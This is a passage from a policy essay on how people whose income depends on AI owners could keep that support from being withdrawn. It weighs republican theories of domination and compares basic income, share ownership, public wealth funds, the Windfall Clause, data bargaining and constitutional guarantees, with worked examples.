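The 88% calculation also assumes that nobody stops the generous owner. In practice, a donor may need permission from a government or from more powerful owners. George Soros spent decades funding education and civil society groups in Hungary, but in 2018 his foundation moved its Budapest office to Berlin because the Hungarian government was passing laws to restrict the groups the foundation supported. Thiel's campaign against the Giving Pledge is a much milder case, since he is only trying to persuade others.

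Suppose again that each of 20 owners has a 10% chance of being generous, but also a 5% chance of being both hostile to such gifts and strong enough to block them. The chance that at least one owner is generous and none is hostile is

0.95^20 − 0.85^20 = 32%

Having more owners raises the chance that at least one will be kind, but also the chance that at least one will be hostile. With 100 owners, the chance that none is a blocker falls below 1%.

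The worry that other owners would block a generous one may be too pessimistic. Most owners would lose nothing if someone else fed the public, so few would have a reason to interfere, and courts that protect property would also protect an owner's right to give it away. Rivals would have a clearer motive to interfere if the gifts won political loyalty, because even a kind owner who supported a hundred million voters would worry them.

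### A kind master is still a master

Suppose all these problems have good answers, and one generous owner pays the household $4,000 a month for life. Some philosophers would say its members are still not free. The historian Quentin Skinner, in *Liberty before Liberalism* (1998), traces this idea to Roman law, which divided people into the free and those under someone else's power. A slave in a Roman comedy might do as he pleases because his master is mild or away, but he is still a slave because his master can punish him at any time.

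Philip Pettit turned this idea into a modern theory in *Republicanism* (1997). In his terms, one person *dominates* another if they can interfere in the other's choices at will, even if they never do. One of his later examples is Nora, the wife in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband adores her and lets her do almost anything, but nineteenth-century law and custom allow him to stop her. Pettit thinks Nora is unfree because she needs her husband's permission, even if he always gives it.

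Domination can change how people behave, because those who depend on someone's goodwill have reason to watch his moods, flatter him and keep quiet about his faults. Richard Ely noticed this in Pullman, where residents were afraid to criticise a company that had so far treated most of them well. A household that depends on the owners of AI might likewise stay away from a protest without being threatened.

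In replies published in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008), Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of the republican view, argue that freedom depends on how probable interference is. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could rule his neighbours but prefers to live alone in a cave. It seems odd to say that he has made them unfree just by being strong. Suppose one owner has a 1% chance of halving a household's payment in any year, and another a 20% chance. Over 30 years, the chance of a cut is about 26% with the first owner and almost 100% with the second. If both owners are equally free to make the cut, both dominate the household in Pettit's sense, but the household would be right to care a great deal about the difference in risk.

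Pettit replies that if only probability mattered, people could make themselves freer by flattering their master until he was less likely to hurt them, which seems absurd. Carter and Kramer respond that their account also counts this flattery as a loss of freedom. Someone who has to flatter the owner can no longer both speak her mind and keep her income, so she has fewer combinations of choices open to her. They therefore agree with Pettit about most real masters, but disagree about the rare one who would go on paying his dependants no matter what they said.

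The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that if the mere ability to interfere makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free, even in a good democracy, because any majority could gang up on a minority if it chose to. Republicans usually reply that citizens share control over a democratic government, while Nora has no control over her husband's power. If that reply is right, freedom depends on control, which the household also lacks.

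Carter and Kramer are probably right that a power nobody is likely to use does little harm to people's freedom. Someone deciding where to live might do better under a private owner who would almost certainly keep paying than under a government with fair elections and no money. But the owner would still be unaccountable, because people could not punish or replace a generous owner any more than a mean one. A household would also have trouble telling whether the chance of the owner cutting its payment was 1% or 20%, since both would look the same until the payment fell.

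## Ways to make support hard to withdraw

Debates about sharing the gains from AI usually focus on how much money people would get, but people with no economic leverage also have to worry about how long they would keep it. Four questions help compare the proposals: what people would receive, who could take it back, how fast they could do so, and what they would lose by doing it.

### $1,000 a month from a budget or from shares

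Suppose Ana receives $1,000 a month from the government, and the legislature must approve the money each year. Her neighbour Ben gets the same amount from shares in AI companies, which he holds in his own name. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, he would need shares worth $300,000. Many AI companies pay small dividends or none, so he would get much of his income by selling a few shares each year.

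The government could end Ana's payment just by leaving it out of the next budget. She could not demand compensation, since *Flemming v. Nestor* held that even people who had paid into Social Security for decades had no property right to their benefits. The cut would lose politicians some votes and save the government money.

Ending Ben's income would be harder, and there are four main ways to try:

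1. A company's board could stop paying dividends at a single meeting. But the profits would stay in a company that Ben partly owns, so he could sell shares instead.
2. The board could issue new shares to the founders for almost nothing. If this doubled the number of shares, Ben's would lose about half their value. Other investors would lose just as much, and they could vote against the plan or sue.
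3. The legislature could tax the shares or the income from them. It would need a new law, and it would anger every shareholder who had to pay.
4. The legislature could take the shares. In the United States the Constitution requires fair compensation, so the government would owe Ben about $300,000.

Ben is protected largely because he owns the same kind of shares as rich people. If the government had given the public a special class of shares with weaker rights, rich people could damage those shares without damaging their own. Unlike Ana, Ben also risks losing money when the market falls. The Nasdaq index, which consists largely of technology shares, fell by more than 75% between March 2000 and October 2002, although nobody had decided to make shareholders poorer. A household would be safer with both kinds of income.

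The table gives rough answers to the four questions for the main proposals.

| Proposal | What people receive | Who could take it back | How fast | Main cost of doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income paid from taxes | money | legislature | one budget | votes |
| Public fund that owns AI shares | money | legislature | one budget, or years if regions must agree | votes |
| Shares in people's own names | shares, perhaps with votes | company boards or legislature | months to years | lawsuits, compensation, investors' trust |
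| Windfall Clause, a contract to donate huge profits | donations | the company, if the other party agrees or cannot enforce it | months | damages, reputation |
| Universal basic compute | computing power | whoever runs the data centre | seconds | angry users |
| Collective bargaining over data | payment and a say in how companies use the data | AI companies that find other data | the next contract | loss of new data |
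| Constitutional guarantee | a minimum income | a very large majority, or a government that defies the courts | usually years | a political crisis |
| Keeping people useful | work that pays | nobody, but better AI could end it | gradually | none |

### Taxing capital or sharing it out

Amodei would pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026). *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), a survey of such proposals, proposes linking the payment to the country's total income from capital, so that it keeps pace with growth. But the survey points out that owners would have a reason to lobby for a payment that grew more slowly.

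The main alternative in their survey is *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Either policy can produce the same incomes. Suppose that all income comes from capital, and that one person's capital earns $190 and another's earns $10. A 50% tax, shared equally, leaves them with $145 and $55. Taking half of the capital itself and dividing it equally gives the same result. In both cases

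gap afterwards = (1 − share redistributed) × gap before

so the gap falls from $180 to $90. After the tax, though, the richer person still owns 95% of the capital, and repealing the tax would restore the old gap at once. After the transfer of capital, the poorer person owns 27.5% of it, and somebody would have to take it away.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour spreading AI shares widely for another reason. Nobody knows how AI will develop, and shares would act as insurance. The shares would probably be worth most if AI took over most jobs, which is when people would need them.

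### A public fund or private accounts

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which the companies would pay in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to them, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, treats them as advertising by a company that is preparing to sell shares to the public.

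Even a half stake in these companies would not support many people today. If the three were worth $3 trillion together (an invented figure), Sanders's fund would own $1.5 trillion. A 4% return would give each of about 340 million Americans $176 a year. To pay everyone $1,000 a month at that return, the fund would need about $102 trillion. But its payments would grow with the companies, without a new tax.

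Citizens would have no shares of their own in such a fund, so a legislature could spend the returns on something else. Canada has made this harder for its public pension fund. According to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, the law keeps the fund's assets separate from the government's money, and changing that law requires broad agreement among the provinces. Under similar rules, the national government could not halve the household's payment by itself. But a government that owned half of the leading AI companies would also need its taxpayers less, as rentier states do.

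Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) proposes individual accounts instead. It would extend the investment accounts that the US government now opens for newborn children, aiming to cover all working-age adults, and let AI companies' shares help fund them. Anthropic wants the accounts to start before job losses are visible, so the money has time to grow. It accepts that they could not make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. At 7% a year, $10,000 would grow to about $20,000 in ten years and take roughly 50 years to reach Ben's $300,000.

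Anthropic would let people spend the money on retraining or on moving to find work. That would help someone who lost one job, but the account might already be empty if they then lost the new job to AI too. Growiec and colleagues think people should not be able to sell or accumulate such holdings, because inequality would return. Russia had this problem after 1992, when it gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. But a ban on selling would also prevent people from getting their money out if they feared that the government was about to take it.

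### A contract to share a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. An earlier version (2019) limits this to profits that a company could earn only through breakthroughs that transform the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, so they might never reach a particular household. *Democratising AI* (2023) places the idea between philanthropy and taxation, because companies could choose whether to sign but the contract would then bind them.

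Suppose, roughly as in the 2020 report's own illustration, that a company owes nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion and the company earns $3 trillion, it owes

1% × $0.9 trillion + 20% × $2 trillion = $409 billion

That is about 14% of its profit, or $51 for each of 8 billion people. A state could still tax the rest, because a private contract cannot override a tax law.

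Cullen O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, that corporate law should allow companies to sign such a contract. Enforcing it may be harder. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, so a contract with a charity that the company controlled would offer little protection. A company might also move its profits to a new firm that hadn't signed the contract.

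*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models whether companies racing to build powerful AI would join a windfall clause. In the model, companies gain from joining in a wide range of cases and seldom want to leave, even after learning how capable their rivals are. OpenAI's decision to drop its profit cap is a reason for caution, though the cap was a different kind of promise.

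### Computing power, data and useful work

Some proposals would restore a little economic leverage by giving people something that others need. In 2024 Sam Altman suggested *universal basic compute*, in which everyone would own a slice of a future AI model's computing power to use, sell or give away. OpenAI's 2026 policy paper treats access to AI as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. If millions of people owned computing power that companies wanted, they could jointly refuse to rent it out. But the machines would be in somebody else's data centre, and the operator could cut the owners off in seconds.

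People might instead bargain over data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, note that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero and a single writer or researcher has little bargaining power. They want large groups of writers, researchers and others who produce information to negotiate together over how AI companies may use their work and how much the companies pay for it. Under competition law, a joint refusal to sell can look like a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to make clear that such groups are legal.

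A group like this could withhold only new information, since AI companies already have copies of much that people have published. Nurses who record how they treat patients might get good terms for a while. But if machines took over the treatment, they would also produce the records.

Drago and Laine do not think laws and institutions can protect people for long once the powerful no longer need them. They would therefore try to keep people economically useful by building AI tools that need human direction and letting people run AI on computers they own. Later, each person might have AI agents that relied on that person's judgement and earned income for them. Drago and Laine would also forbid AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Wider access to powerful AI would help criminals too, so Drago and Laine want governments to pay for better defences against engineered diseases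 and cyberattacks.

Keeping people economically useful would be the most direct answer to the argument, because owners would still have a selfish reason to care about them. It is also the least secure, since people would lose their leverage as soon as AI worked better without them, even if nobody had chosen to take it away. Drago and Laine accept that it would not last forever. One of their hopeful examples was Cursor, a popular coding tool that left the programmer in charge. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said it intended to end the tool's access to its models. People who work with AI they do not own can lose their usefulness because of another company's decision.

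### A minimum income in the constitution

Drago and Laine also suggest constitutional rules that oblige governments to meet people's basic needs. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has enforced such a rule. It concluded that the constitution's protection of human dignity gives everyone in the country a right to a minimum decent standard of living. In 2012 it ruled that benefits for asylum seekers, unchanged since 1993 although prices had risen by more than 30%, were plainly too low, and it ordered an immediate increase. In 2019 it struck down penalties that took away 60% or more of an unemployed person's basic benefit.

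The asylum seekers could not vote, and the law severely restricted their right to work, so their case is good evidence that courts can protect people who lack leverage. The court even corrected a loss caused by inflation, a kind of loss that voters elsewhere have found hard to resist. But the court guarantees only a minimum. If $2,000 a month covered the household's basic needs, a similar court might allow the government to halve the household's payment.

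### Cost, work and capital flight

The simplest objection is cost. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would take about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly 60% of what the federal government collected in 2025. The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay as much in extra tax as they received. Growth would also make the payments easier to afford, but in the early years the government would probably have to make them smaller or limit them to people who had lost work.

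Another objection is that people would stop working. Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have generally found only small effects on work. In one that Altman helped fund, 1,000 people with low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. A permanent payment might have a larger effect, since people would be less afraid to leave their jobs. If AI did most of the work, a drop in human work would hardly matter to the economy. Before then, a secure income could even give workers more leverage, because they could afford to strike for longer.

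Capital flight is probably the most serious of the three objections. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, draws on studies of wealth taxes and assumes that owners move about 2% of their shares abroad for each percentage point of tax. They also find ways to declare less of what remains. Together, these assumptions imply

share of expected revenue collected = (1 − tax rate)^0.75 × (1 − 2 × tax rate)

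A 2% wealth tax would then raise about 95% of what it would raise if nobody reacted, and a 10% tax about 74%. The second figure is very uncertain because few countries have tried such a high rate.

Governments can make support harder to withdraw by taxing things that are hard to move. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan to base companies' contributions on their sales in the country. They also discuss requiring companies to buy permits before building robots or computing capacity, and sharing the revenue among citizens. Land can't be moved, but land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of national income. Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on consumption taxes at first, which owners pay when they spend their money. Those taxes would stop working if AI systems came to use much of the economy's output themselves.

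A tax on AI use is popular but has practical problems. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) favour a point-of-sale surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Critics cited by Wossnig reply that AI companies decide for themselves how to count tokens, and that token prices have fallen so fast that a fixed charge would soon be far too high or almost worthless.

Wossnig finds that in countries that import AI, most of these taxes fail to capture the profits that go abroad. A levy on AI companies' local sales, or on licence fees paid abroad, can capture them. But a small country may not be able to keep such a levy. Canada dropped its technology tax under American pressure.

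### Binding owners while they still need people

The best time to demand a guarantee is while owners still need people's work, because owners can later break an ordinary promise with little consequence. *The Windfall Clause* likewise recommends that companies sign before any of them has a serious chance of a windfall. Suppose ten equal companies each have a 10% chance of becoming the one that owes $409 billion. Signing now would cost each company about $41 billion on average. Once the winner was known, refusing to sign would save it the full $409 billion.

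The time available may be short. In April 2025 Drago and Laine calculated that, if the length of task AI could manage kept doubling every seven months, AI would be almost seven years away from reliably doing tasks that take a person a month. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at just over four months. At that rate, the wait would be about four years, counted from April 2025. Anthropic would support rules that slowed the replacement of workers if unemployment reached about 10% and the economy could not adapt, and it wants those rules to apply to every company.

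Early action is difficult because most people don't yet need protection. With American unemployment at 4%, few voters would strike for a payment they might want in ten years. By the time they wanted it, they might have less to bargain with. Governments could agree on the rules now and start the payments only if they become necessary. OpenAI's policy paper proposes safety nets that switch on automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Politicians who wanted to stop the support would then have to vote against it.

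Rules of this kind have to be enforced, and a government with enough power can take even savings that people hold in their own names. In 2010 about three million Hungarians had private pension accounts. The government, which had a two-thirds majority in parliament, told them to move their savings to the state or stop earning a state pension in future. It had just limited the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws. By the deadline at the end of January 2011, about 97% of the account holders had given way, even though they still had jobs and votes. The state took over savings worth roughly $14 billion.

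The Hungarian accounts had few of the protections that careful design could provide. They belonged mainly to ordinary workers, so rich investors had little to lose, and no region or outside body had to agree to the change. If the accounts had held the same shares as the country's richest families, and several regions had needed to approve any change to the rules, the government would have faced stronger opponents. It might still have won, but probably not within a few months.
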